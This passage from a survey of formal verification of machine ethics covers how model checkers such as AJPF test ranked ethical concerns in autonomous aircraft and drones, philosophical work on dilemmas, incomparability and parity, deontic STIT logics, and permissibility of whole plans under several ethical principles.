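| Damage to critical infrastructure | 4 | not listed |
| Collision with objects on the ground | 3 | 3 |
| The 500-foot rule | 2 | 2 |

The two lists agree on the concerns they share, but neither compares a mid-air collision with landing among people. A program that merged the lists by number would choose a mid-air collision (4) over landing among people (5), and would treat a mid-air collision and damage to critical infrastructure as equally bad. Only ETHAN's runway scenario ranks both kinds of collision, and its text places hitting a crewed aircraft above hitting people.

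The properties that AJPF checks have the same problem. They require every untried plan to violate something at least as serious as the agent's own plan does, but neither φ₂ nor φ₃ is known to be at least as serious as the other. If the agent picks the plan that violates φ₂ while the other plan violates only φ₃, the property for φ₂ fails, and if it picks the other plan, the property for φ₃ fails. The model checker therefore reports a counterexample either way.

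Contexts can also contradict each other. If φ₂ is worse than φ₁ in c₁ but φ₁ is worse than φ₂ in c₂, then pooling the comparisons gives both φ₁ ≼ φ₂ and φ₂ ≼ φ₁, a tie that holds in neither context. Such ties can spread to other concerns. Suppose that c₁ ranks φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ in increasing order of seriousness, and that the only comparison in c₂ is that φ₁ is worse than φ₃. By transitivity, all three concerns become equal, even though φ₂ is worse than φ₁ in c₁ and c₂ does not compare the two.

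Dennis and colleagues recognised that the order on plans would have to handle both missing comparisons and conflicts, and left this to future work. JUNO, a later system from Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, avoids conflicts by requiring contexts that can apply together to agree wherever their settings overlap.

### Trying every combination of inputs

Supporters of the method can answer much of this well by pointing out that the designers do not have to predict what will happen. Fisher and colleagues first analyse the agent's program to find which perceptions it can receive. They then use AJPF to explore every combination of these in an *unrestricted environment*, where any input may appear or disappear each time the agent reads its sensors, whatever the agent has just done.

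This makes the proof stronger. Dennis and colleagues describe the environment model as a coarse over-approximation because it includes everything the agent could receive from the real world and much that it never would. A property that holds on all of the model's runs also holds on the smaller set that can really occur. With n true-or-false inputs, the checker has 2ⁿ combinations to try at each step, so twenty inputs give more than a million.

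Dennis's keynote paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports how restricting the environment shortened a team's proof about a cruise control. The system had four inputs, giving 16 combinations: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The team checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With all 16 combinations allowed, the proof took about 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. The team then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which rules out six combinations. This reduced the proof to about eight minutes and 1,677 states.

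The assumptions behind this saving can also hide a fault in the program. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate in an unsafe situation. When the team removed this safeguard, the program no longer satisfied the property in the unrestricted environment, but it still passed the check that used the assumptions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical cruise control that crashes if the driver presses both pedals. A check that leaves out this combination succeeds, but the real system fails when a driver presses both.

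Exhaustive checking can also expose sequences of events that designers overlook. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite would always eventually get onto its path. The attempt failed and revealed several bugs. In one, the satellite could try to move to two places at once if it was ordered to a new position while recovering from a broken fuel line.

The same method can cover changes of context. Dennis and colleagues treat the facts that determine JUNO's contexts as inputs, so AJPF explores every combination of the declared contexts and every order in which they can occur. Designers therefore do not have to predict which contexts will coincide, but they still have to decide what the agent should do when they do. The checker can reach a state in which c₁ and c₂ both apply, but it cannot supply the missing comparison between φ₂ and φ₃.

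The method's more basic limit is that its 2ⁿ combinations cover only the inputs somebody declared. The toy robot has two, obstacle and path. Suppose it sometimes crosses a railway line, where stopping is dangerous. The checker still visits four states, but each now represents situations both on the rails and elsewhere. Because the robot has no input for rails, it does the same thing in both. The property □(obstacle → stop) holds, and nobody can write a better one using only the words "obstacle", "path", "stop" and "follow". A checker could find the run in which the robot stops on the line only after someone had thought of railways and added "on the rails" as a third input, which would double the number of combinations to eight.

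Analysing the program finds only the inputs that the program can already use, so any feature the designers overlooked when they wrote the guards will also be missing from the environment model. Trying more combinations cannot help, because the checker can vary only the features that someone has named.

The closed-world assumption treats missing information as false, so a run in which the agent receives no report of people in the field represents both an empty field and a crowded one with a broken camera. The designers could separate these cases by giving each input a third value, "unknown". This would raise the number of combinations from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ, or from 16 to 81 for the cruise control, but they could then check that the agent takes more care when it lacks information.

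Dennis and colleagues also use the closed-world assumption to decide which contexts apply. If the sensors fail to report a fire, the agent uses the settings for a house that is not on fire. If nobody declared a context, the agent has no guard to test for it and continues with the settings its existing beliefs select. Above the flooded town, ETHAN would use its ranking for an ordinary fuel emergency.

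## Why a dilemma can leave several acceptable plans

Even if ETHAN's designers had foreseen the flood and ranked the concerns that apply in it, the agent might still have several acceptable plans, meaning plans that the ethical standard in force does not rule out. The plans may be tied, they may be incomparable, the ranking may lack a comparison between them, or people or theories may disagree about them. A program that treats all four cases as ties misclassifies the other three.

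### Ties, incomparable plans, gaps and disagreements

In a tie, the plans are equally good. For example, if ETHAN can reach two empty fields, and landing in either would violate only the 500-foot rule, the choice between them makes no ethical difference.

Incomparable plans are harder to deal with. Suppose an aircraft can land only on the ruins of a medieval chapel or on the nesting ground of a rare bird. Someone who knows exactly what each landing would destroy may judge that neither is worse, but still not consider the losses equal. If they were equal, sparing a few more of the chapel's stones would make landing there the better choice, and it doesn't seem to.

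Sometimes two outcomes are unranked only because the program doesn't include a comparison between them. For example, when two of ETHAN's lists applied at once, it had no ranking between a mid-air collision and landing among people. The designers may well have a firm view about which is worse, but nobody asked them for it.

Disagreement can arise even when every ranking is complete. Suppose a wildlife drone must fly over either village gardens or a seal colony. The villagers consider the loss of their privacy worse, and the wardens consider disturbing the seals worse. Each group's ranking leaves one acceptable route, but the routes differ.

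In the table, p ≼ q means that plan p is no worse than plan q.

| Reason | What the program has | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | both p ≼ q and q ≼ p | a coin, or any small improvement to one plan |
| Incomparable plans | neither p ≼ q nor q ≼ p | no small improvement, and perhaps nothing |
| Gap in the ranking | neither p ≼ q nor q ≼ p | the missing comparison |
| Disagreement | only p ≼ q in one ranking, only q ≼ p in another | a decision about whose ranking counts |

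The program cannot distinguish a pair of incomparable plans from a pair the designers never considered, because both appear as a missing comparison. To separate the two cases, the designers would have to record which pairs they had considered. Pooling the rankings can also turn a disagreement into a tie, as it did with conflicting contexts.

### When every plan violates a requirement

Writers on machine ethics often call any hard choice a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out a stricter sense that philosophers also use, in which an agent ought to do each of two things, it can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Whatever the agent does, it does something wrong, so it has no acceptable plan.

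Many moral conflicts are not genuine dilemmas. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. Preventing harm clearly overrides the duty to return the weapon, so one plan is right. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also doesn't count it as a dilemma when an agent must choose among equally needy people, can't help them all, and owes none of them help in particular. Failing to confer a benefit is not always wrong, so the agent has several acceptable plans.

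ETHAN's ranking turns most conflicts into cases like Socrates's, because a graver concern overrides a lesser one. The philosopher W. D. Ross doubted that moral rules have any such fixed order. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be mild and the promise very important. A ranking also doesn't help when a rule conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. She has the same duty to protect each child. The Bristol robot faced a much milder version when two "humans" were heading for the hole and it could reach only one.

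Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that such cases do not prove the rules inconsistent. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if all of them could be true together, and Marcus defined consistency for rules in the same way. Rules are consistent, on her definition, if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances (her definition is quoted in McConnell 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). Consistent rules may therefore still conflict in our world.

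For example, the toy robot's rules "stop if there is an obstacle" and "follow the path if there is one", read as strict requirements, are consistent because there could be a world in which obstacles never appear on paths. In a real corridor, they conflict when someone leaves a box on the path. A consistency check in Marcus's sense would therefore pass rules that fail in use. A model checker would find the conflict unless the modeller assumed that obstacles never appear on paths, in which case the proof would apply only to Marcus's conflict-free world.

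Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view of dilemmas with the case of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but can save only one. Marcus holds that a moral code that leads to such a conflict is still an adequate guide if it includes a second-order principle to avoid situations of conflict. For an uncrewed aircraft, this principle would apply long before the emergency, when someone decides how much fuel to load and which towns to fly over.

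McConnell accepts that conflicting rules can be consistent but thinks this does not help someone who faces the conflict. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The lawyer could easily meet both duties if clients never lied under oath, but has no guidance when a client does lie. McConnell suspects that such guidance is what Kant, Mill and Ross really wanted when they tried to exclude dilemmas from their theories.

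Dilemmas also clash with two principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Write O*A* for "the agent ought to do *A*". The argument has four steps:

1. The agent faces a dilemma, so O*A* and O*B* are both true.
2. The agent cannot do both, so doing *B* means not doing *A*.
3. If the agent ought to do something, it also ought to do whatever necessarily comes with doing it. Since O*B* is true, O(not *A*) is true.
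4. No action is both obligatory and forbidden. Since O*A* is true, O(not *A*) is false, which contradicts step 3.

Anyone who believes in strict dilemmas has to give up the principle in step 3 or step 4, usually the one in step 3. Opponents keep both principles and reject step 1. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts are insoluble but argues that the agent's only obligation is then to do one thing or the other, O(*A* or *B*). This turns a case with no acceptable plan into one with two. Most people also judge that a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning swimmers may save either.

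Some philosophers find this either-or duty less convincing when every option is forbidden, as in Sophie's case. An aircraft emergency is often closer to Sophie's case than to the rescuer's, because each landing would harm or endanger somebody. Marcus and Bernard Williams pointed out that people in such situations feel guilt whatever they do, and argued that the guilt is appropriate. Their critics reply that regret would be enough. An army medic who amputates a leg without sufficient anaesthetic regrets the pain but has done nothing wrong. Whichever side is right, a machine's operator has a reason to record what each chosen plan violated, because even someone who acted rightly may owe an explanation or amends. Ross held this view about a person who breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need.

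### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers disagree about whether any plans really are incomparable. The chapel and the nesting ground might be equally bad places to land, or one might be worse in a way that nobody can detect. The main argument against both suggestions is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and the philosopher Ruth Chang sets out in *The Possibility of Parity*. Let A and B be two options, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A.

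1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse, and not equally good.

The first premise is consistent with A and B being equally good. But if they were, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the example of a choice between careers in law and philosophy, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, the careers are incomparable.

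A sceptic can reply that law and philosophy differ in so many respects that we may not know which is better or whether they are exactly equal. Chang answers with an example. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. The example is persuasive about taste but less so about emergency landings, where the facts are uncertain and nobody has that kind of authority.

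Chang therefore also gives an abstract version of the argument that does not depend on a judgment about any particular pair. The legal career is better than the philosophical career if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. The argument assumes that a single dollar can never change the legal career from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption.

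This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and a few grains. Another reply, based on this resemblance, is that "better" is vague and the careers are a borderline case. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects along these lines that the argument cannot distinguish incomparable options from ones whose comparison is merely indeterminate.

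In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang distinguishes hard cases from vague ones by what happens when someone settles the matter by decree. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can simply decide to call him bald, and no further question remains. But if we decree that investment banking is a better career than interior design, how the two careers compare is as open as before. This seems right about careers, and about the chapel and the nesting ground too, since an official who declared one landing "better" would not have answered anyone who asked why.

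Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, because they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

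This step is the weakest part of the case for parity. *Parity and Comparability* argues that the principle about small changes may assume what Chang needs to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the series of small changes relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap".

A program that chooses among plans needs to distinguish ties from pairs in which neither plan is better but the two are not equally good. This is true whichever view of parity is right, since both views accept that such pairs exist. The governor on the humanoid robot broke its remaining ties by comparing waiting times or walking distances, which is sensible when the tasks are equally good. If a program applied the same rule to incomparable plans, it could choose between the chapel and the birds based on a few metres of travel. Designers can use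 the small-improvement argument as a test, by improving one plan slightly and asking the people who set the ranking whether it is now the better one. If they say no, the plans were not tied.

### One drone and three ethical theories

A property for a model checker to test is hard to write when nobody agrees on what the agent should do. Dennis and Fisher see this as an obvious challenge to verifying machine ethics. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Small changes in the problem's presentation alter people's judgements, and many of its variants have no generally agreed answer. Designers who cannot define the correct output for one input can hardly do so for all inputs.

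Choosing an ethical theory does not remove the difficulty, because theories also disagree. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) formalizes three theories and applies them to the same case. A military drone is on its way to destroy an automated launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can either put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat, or destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

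Under each theory, a decision is acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. In the utilitarian version, a decision is preferred if both its good outcomes and its bad outcomes are preferable to those of the alternative. In the deontological version, a decision is acceptable if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever its outcomes. In the version of double effect, a decision is acceptable only if it is not bad in itself, no bad outcome is the means to a good one, and the bad outcomes are in proportion to the good ones.

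| Theory | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, without comparing people and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with people above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect, looser test of proportion | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect, stricter test of proportion | unacceptable | unacceptable |

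The first row shows a gap in the ranking. Once Bonnemains and colleagues added the preference for people over goods, the utilitarian version selected a single decision. They admit that this preference is questionable too, because it treats any harm to people as worse than any loss of goods, however small the harm or large the loss. Ross's objection to fixed orders also applies to this preference.

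The deontological version accepts both decisions because the team assumed that both are good in themselves. This does not mean that they are equally good overall, because this version does not take their consequences into account.

Double effect rejects shielding the civilians because the destruction of the drone is the means of saving them. The same condition stopped the smart home from evacuating its residents, and Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine shouldn't be expected to sacrifice itself for a human life. The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how one compares the only bad outcome, harm to the civilians, with the good ones. The looser test requires this harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, and the team assumed that it is proportionate to saving the factory. The stricter test requires it to be proportionate to every benefit, and it is not proportionate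 to the survival of the drone.

The choice of how to compare sets therefore determines whether the drone has one acceptable plan or none. Under the looser test, double effect recommends exactly what the utilitarian version that ranks people above goods rules out. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single theory is enough for an ethical decision. Their results more firmly support the narrower claim that "acceptable" has no definite meaning in a specification until someone states the theory, the values fed into it and the rule for combining them.

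### Binding requirements and open choices

People can disagree about some choices without disagreeing about all of them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes *hard* ethics from *soft* ethics. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses hard ethics to mean the requirements that law, regulation and safety impose, and soft ethics to mean the choices that remain open within them. It gives the example of a drone that monitors the environment. The drone must obey aviation safety rules and airspace restrictions, whatever anyone prefers. How it balances data quality against people's privacy and the disturbance to wildlife is a matter of soft ethics, and reasonable people may want different balances in different places or seasons.

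In these terms, the villagers and the wardens disagree about soft ethics. Both can accept that the drone must stay out of a nearby airport's approach path, and a designer can specify that requirement without first deciding whether gardens matter more than seals. Autili and colleagues argue that no regulation could settle the remaining questions, because several behaviours may be ethically defensible and designers cannot list in advance everything relevant to the choice.

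The boundary is less firm than the names suggest. The defence lawyer's two duties are both binding, so hard ethics can contain a conflict that leaves no acceptable plan. Emergencies blur the boundary further, because ETHAN may then break the 500-foot rule, which is a legal requirement on an ordinary flight. Designers who use the distinction therefore have to decide which requirements have no exceptions and check that the agent can always meet all of them together.

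### The case for one answer

Many engineers and regulators would still prefer a machine that has exactly one right answer in every situation, with good reason, because people who act around the machine need to know what it will do. When two aircraft approach head-on, it doesn't matter whether both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they may collide. The Rules of the Air remove this danger by setting one direction for everyone. McConnell quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier's more general point that a theory cannot coordinate people's actions if it directs them to act in ways that frustrate one another.

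A single answer also makes it easier to hold someone to account. An investigator who can state which plan the aircraft should have chosen can treat any other choice as a fault and ask who caused it, but if four plans were acceptable, the manufacturer can defend whichever of them the aircraft chose. The same difficulty arises earlier, during certification. An assessor can compare a machine's output with one expected answer, but people may dispute which answers belong on a list of acceptable ones.

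Defenders can add that moral philosophy has the same ideal. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) describes a coherent moral theory as one that covers its subject without gaps or inconsistencies. A theory that gives no verdict, or two incompatible ones, fails to guide people, which is one of its main tasks.

These are strong reasons for making the machine's choice predictable, but they do not show that only one plan is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that permits several actions still guides the agent, who must do one of them but may choose any. A designer can write a specification that accepts either of two landings and a program that always takes the same one, by a published rule. Turning right is such a rule, and adopting it does not require believing that turning left is morally worse.

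A tie-break causes trouble when it hides why several plans remained. Suppose a program always takes the first plan on its list. If the plans are truly tied, nothing is lost. But if the ranking has a gap, the tie-break hides a question that the designers could have answered, and if people disagree, it favors one side without revealing the disagreement. For example, if the planner happens to list routes from north to south, the drone will fly over the same gardens every day, whereas a coin toss would at least have split the nuisance between the gardens and the seals. A program that reported undecided cases would preserve this information.

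A tie-break can also mislead anyone who relies on a proof. AJPF returns a counterexample whichever of two incomparable plans ETHAN picks, so a designer may be tempted to rank one above the other. The proof then succeeds, but it shows only that the agent follows a ranking that nobody made on ethical grounds.

Repeated tie-breaks can leave someone with a worse option than one they turned down, even if no single choice was irrational. In Chang's example, someone arbitrarily chooses a career in interior design over one in banking. They are then offered the same banking career without its year-end bonus. This choice is also hard, so they again decide arbitrarily, and they take the offer. They end up with a worse version of the career they first turned down.

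An aircraft that replans in flight could do the same. Suppose it arbitrarily prefers the nesting ground to the chapel. The wind then shifts so that landing at the chapel would destroy slightly more of the ruin, and the aircraft breaks the tie again, this time choosing the chapel. ETHAN's rule against trying the same plan twice would not prevent this, because the more destructive landing counts as a new plan. The aircraft would have to remember that it had preferred the nesting ground, and apply that preference to any chapel landing at least as destructive as the one it turned down.

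## What can be verified when no single plan is right

When only two incomparable plans are left, AJPF returns a counterexample however ETHAN is programmed, so the designers have to change the property they are checking.

### Three demands on the same plans

Suppose an aircraft must choose among three emergency landings: at the edge of the ruined chapel, in the middle of the ruins, where tourists are walking, or on the nesting ground. The middle of the ruins is worse than either of the others, which are incomparable. A designer could make any of these demands:

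- *Pick the best plan.* The chosen plan must be at least as good as every other available plan. No landing meets this demand, because neither the edge of the chapel nor the nesting ground is at least as good as the other.
- *Never pick a dominated plan.* No available plan may be strictly better than the chosen one. The edge of the chapel and the nesting ground both meet this demand, but the middle of the ruins does not.
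- *Guarantee a result whichever acceptable plan the agent picks.* If the acceptable plans are the undominated ones, the tourists are safe either way. There is no such guarantee for the birds or the chapel.

If a ranking compares every pair of plans, a plan that no other plan beats is at least as good as all the others, so avoiding dominated plans is the same as picking a best plan. ETHAN's designers could therefore replace "every untried plan is as bad or worse" with "no untried plan is better" without weakening any result about a complete ranking. When the ranking leaves some plans uncompared, an agent can satisfy the new property even if it could not satisfy the old one.

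The new property becomes easier to satisfy as the ranking compares fewer plans. If the designers compare none, no plan is dominated and every program passes. A proof that an agent avoids dominated plans therefore means little unless we also know how often the ranking leaves more than one plan undominated. Designers can find out by using the model checker to try to prove that this never happens. Each counterexample is a case that the ranking does not settle, and the designers can decide whether the plans are tied, the plans are incomparable, or they forgot to make a comparison.

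A guaranteed result holds for every acceptable plan, so it does not depend on how the agent chooses among them. If every undominated landing keeps people safe, and the agent never picks a dominated one, then the agent keeps people safe whichever landing it chooses. A regulator could then approve the aircraft without first deciding whether birds matter more than chapels.

### One good run or all of them

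A guarantee must hold on every run, but some checks of ethical behaviour test only whether a suitable run exists. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) modelled an uncrewed aircraft that taxis past obstacles, such as buildings and support vehicles, and then takes off. They label each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft must not turn right at a certain distance if it meets an obstacle there. Their algorithm starts with a step from every state to every other state. It then deletes each step that involves a forbidden action and adds a loop that keeps the aircraft where it is.

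They put six queries to the model checker NuSMV:

| Query | Runs it covers |
|---|---|
| Does the aircraft eventually take off? | some run |
| Is it always moving forward, stopped, turning or taking off? | some run |
| Does it stop at some point? | some run |
| Does it reach a distance of 150 metres? | some run |
| Does it never reach a distance of 250 metres? | all runs |
| Does it meet the second obstacle? | some run |

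With 3 to 40 obstacles, each query took between about 41 and 116 milliseconds. The query about all runs was the slowest at every size. Ghosh and Smith conclude that the method scales, but each new obstacle only adds a section to the model. With several aircraft moving at once, the numbers of states would multiply, so these times are little guide to how the method would perform. Ghosh and Smith leave that case to future work.

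A "yes" to the take-off query means that the aircraft has an acceptable route to take-off. That is enough for a planner, which needs only one such route to give the aircraft, but not for verifying an agent that makes its own choices, since the agent may take another route. A query asking whether every run leads to take-off would fail if the aircraft could reach one of the added loops and stay there forever. Checking the model also cannot show whether a program takes forbidden actions, because the algorithm deletes those steps before the checking begins.

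*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) has a similar limit. When queried for ethical plans from a given starting state, its Prolog program returns two that lead to the goal but does not specify which one an agent would follow.

Before a universal check, designers should run an existential one to prove that at least one acceptable plan exists in every state where the agent has to choose. If there are no acceptable plans, any statement about all acceptable plans is trivially true, including the statement that they all keep people safe.

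### What an agent ought to guarantee

Philosophical logic has a precise version of the demand for a guaranteed result. In *dominance act utilitarianism*, which the philosopher John Horty set out in 2001, an agent ought to bring about A if every undominated action guarantees A. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) calls it the most extensively studied logic of its family. (STIT stands for "sees to it that".)

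The definition works as follows:

1. Every possible run from the present moment has a value, which is a number.
2. An action is the set of runs that remain possible once the agent has taken it. Chance and other agents determine which of these runs actually happens.
3. One action is at least as good as another if, for any given choices by the other agents, each of its runs is worth at least as much as each of the other action's runs.
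4. An action is undominated if no other action is strictly better.
5. An action guarantees A if A is true on all its runs.

Horty's rule requires a finite number of actions, which guarantees that at least one is undominated. A search can find such an action by starting with any action and moving to a better one whenever one exists. Because "better" is transitive, the search can never return to an action it has left, so it must stop. With infinitely many actions, each might be worse than the next, in which case none would be undominated and the agent would trivially be obliged to do everything.

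As an example, suppose an aircraft is low on fuel over a flooded town, and the wind will affect how well each landing goes.

| Action | Values of its runs | Keeps the evacuation road clear | Spares the crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the pasture | 5 to 9 | always | always |
| Land in the wheat field | 6 to 8 | always | never |
| Land on the evacuation road | 0 to 3 | never | always |

The best landing on the road is worth 3 and the worst on the pasture is worth 5, so the road is dominated. The ranges for the pasture and the wheat field overlap, so neither dominates the other. Both keep the road clear, so the aircraft ought to keep the road clear. It has no obligation to spare the crops, because the wheat field is undominated and landing there ruins them. In this logic, an agent has permission to do anything it is not obliged to avoid. The aircraft is not obliged to ruin the crops, so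 it has permission to spare them.

Undominated actions may also have nothing relevant in common. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) gives an example in which two actions are undominated and the agent therefore has no obligations.

Actions in this logic are incomparable for a different reason than the chapel and the nesting ground are. Every run has a number, so any two runs are comparable, and two actions can be incomparable only because their outcomes are uncertain. If the outcome of each landing were certain, one landing would be better or they would be tied. Horty's rule would also work with a partial ranking of runs, since it depends only on which actions are better than others, but the existing checking method needs the numbers.

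### Checking for an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, describe their method as the first model-checking algorithm for this logic. The designer gives each step in the model a weight and chooses a function that calculates a run's value from the weights along it. For example, if the weight is the time left before a collision and a run's value is its smallest weight, the best run is the one whose shortest time to collision is longest.

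The algorithm has two stages. For each action available now, it builds a copy of the model in which that action comes first, and computes the highest and lowest values of the runs that follow. It discards an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest. It then uses an ordinary model checker to test whether A holds on every run that starts with a remaining action. A single run without A shows that the agent has no obligation to bring about A. For a given number of options at each state, the computation needed for the second stage grows in proportion to the size of the model, but exponentially with the length of the formula.

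Comparing ranges in this way fits the definition when there is one agent, but it can keep too many actions when other agents also choose. Suppose action K is worth 1 if another car brakes and 5 if it does not, while action L is worth 2 if the car brakes and 6 if it does not. L is better whatever the other car does, but the ranges overlap, so a comparison of ranges alone would keep both actions. The checker might then miss an obligation that the definition implies, but it would not report a false one.

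A positive result means that the agent *has* the obligation, but the agent may still break it. To prove that the agent fulfils its obligations, designers must also show that it always takes an undominated action.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six driving rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. The rules are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Two of the rules, including "be careful of areas with limited visibility", were too vague to translate into the logic.

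The obvious translation of the rule that right of way "is given, not taken" is that each car ought either to stay out of the junction or to have right of way from everyone. Surprisingly, under this translation, a car that skids and cannot help entering the junction ought to make everyone else give way. This was considered unreasonable, so the translation was replaced with a version in which a car that has not been given right of way does not proceed. But the same reasoning seems to apply to the new version, since according to the logic, a car that cannot help proceeding ought to see to it that it has been given right of way.

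Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's more serious finding concerns accidents between other cars. Under Mobileye's proposal, a car is responsible only for possible collisions between itself and others. Yet a car that keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind it to brake and be hit from behind by a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the proposal as allowing a car not to refrain from contributing to such an accident. In Horty's logic, not refraining from something one could avoid is equivalent to doing it, so the rules allow cars to help cause these accidents. This conclusion depends on how they translated the proposal, but the braking example is convincing even without the logic.

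They also checked a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Except in the state where it stays off the motorway, the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, because another driver could always hit it and an agent in this logic is obliged to do only what it can guarantee alone. In a modified model where the other driver was less of a threat, the car was obliged to avoid a collision in the next step when merging, as long as the weights made yielding the only undominated action. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also undominated, the car lost this obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively.

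The method is therefore a good way to find out what a car must do under a given set of weights, which is hard to tell from the numbers alone. It cannot show whether the weights are right, just as ETHAN's proofs could not show whether its ranking was right.

Later work extends this approach to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) replace dominance with expected value, the average value of an action's runs, weighted by their probabilities. Each action then has a single number, so any two actions are either ranked or tied.

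### Judging a plan as a whole

An obligation of this kind concerns the agent's next action, but a plan commits the agent to a series of actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian who did this could never accept a temporary loss, even one needed for a much larger gain later.

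They therefore define what it means for a whole plan to be permissible. Their model contains the agent's actions, events that happen at fixed times, and a number for how good or bad each action and fact is. The definitions cover six principles:

- *Deontological*: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- *Do no harm*: every harm that exists at the end would still exist if the agent had left out any of its actions.
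- *Do no instrumental harm*: no harm is a means to the goal.
- *Double effect*: the plan meets the deontological principle and does no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state is good on balance.
- *Utilitarian*: no reachable state is better than the one in which the plan ends.
- *Asimovian*: no alternative plan would have avoided any harm that exists at the end.

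Lindner and colleagues test these on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can divert the trolley by pulling a lever. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a big man off a footbridge. In both, the five people's survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Acting therefore gives a total of 4, and doing nothing gives −4. Pushing the man has a value of −1 in itself, while pulling the lever is neutral.

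| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | PSPACE-complete |
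| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |

Doing nothing is permissible under the do-no-harm principle, because the bystander's actions did not cause the five deaths. It is impermissible under the Asimovian principle, because pulling the lever or pushing the man would have saved the five. The Asimovian principle leaves no permissible plan in either version, so the agent could not meet a requirement to always pick one.

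The complexity in the last column depends on what the plan must be compared with. For the deontological principle, a program only has to look at each action in the plan once, which takes polynomial time. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to consider all 2ⁿ ways of leaving actions out of a plan with n actions. This problem is co-NP-complete, so a failure has a short proof (the actions to leave out), but no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Utilitarian and Asimovian judgements require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which is PSPACE-complete, as hard as finding out whether a plan exists.

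The definition of a means to an end considers every combination of actions that could be removed from a plan, because removing them only one at a time or all at once can give the wrong answer. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing either light changes nothing, so neither seems to be a means to the goal, but if both are removed, the object is invisible. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, although removing one would change it.

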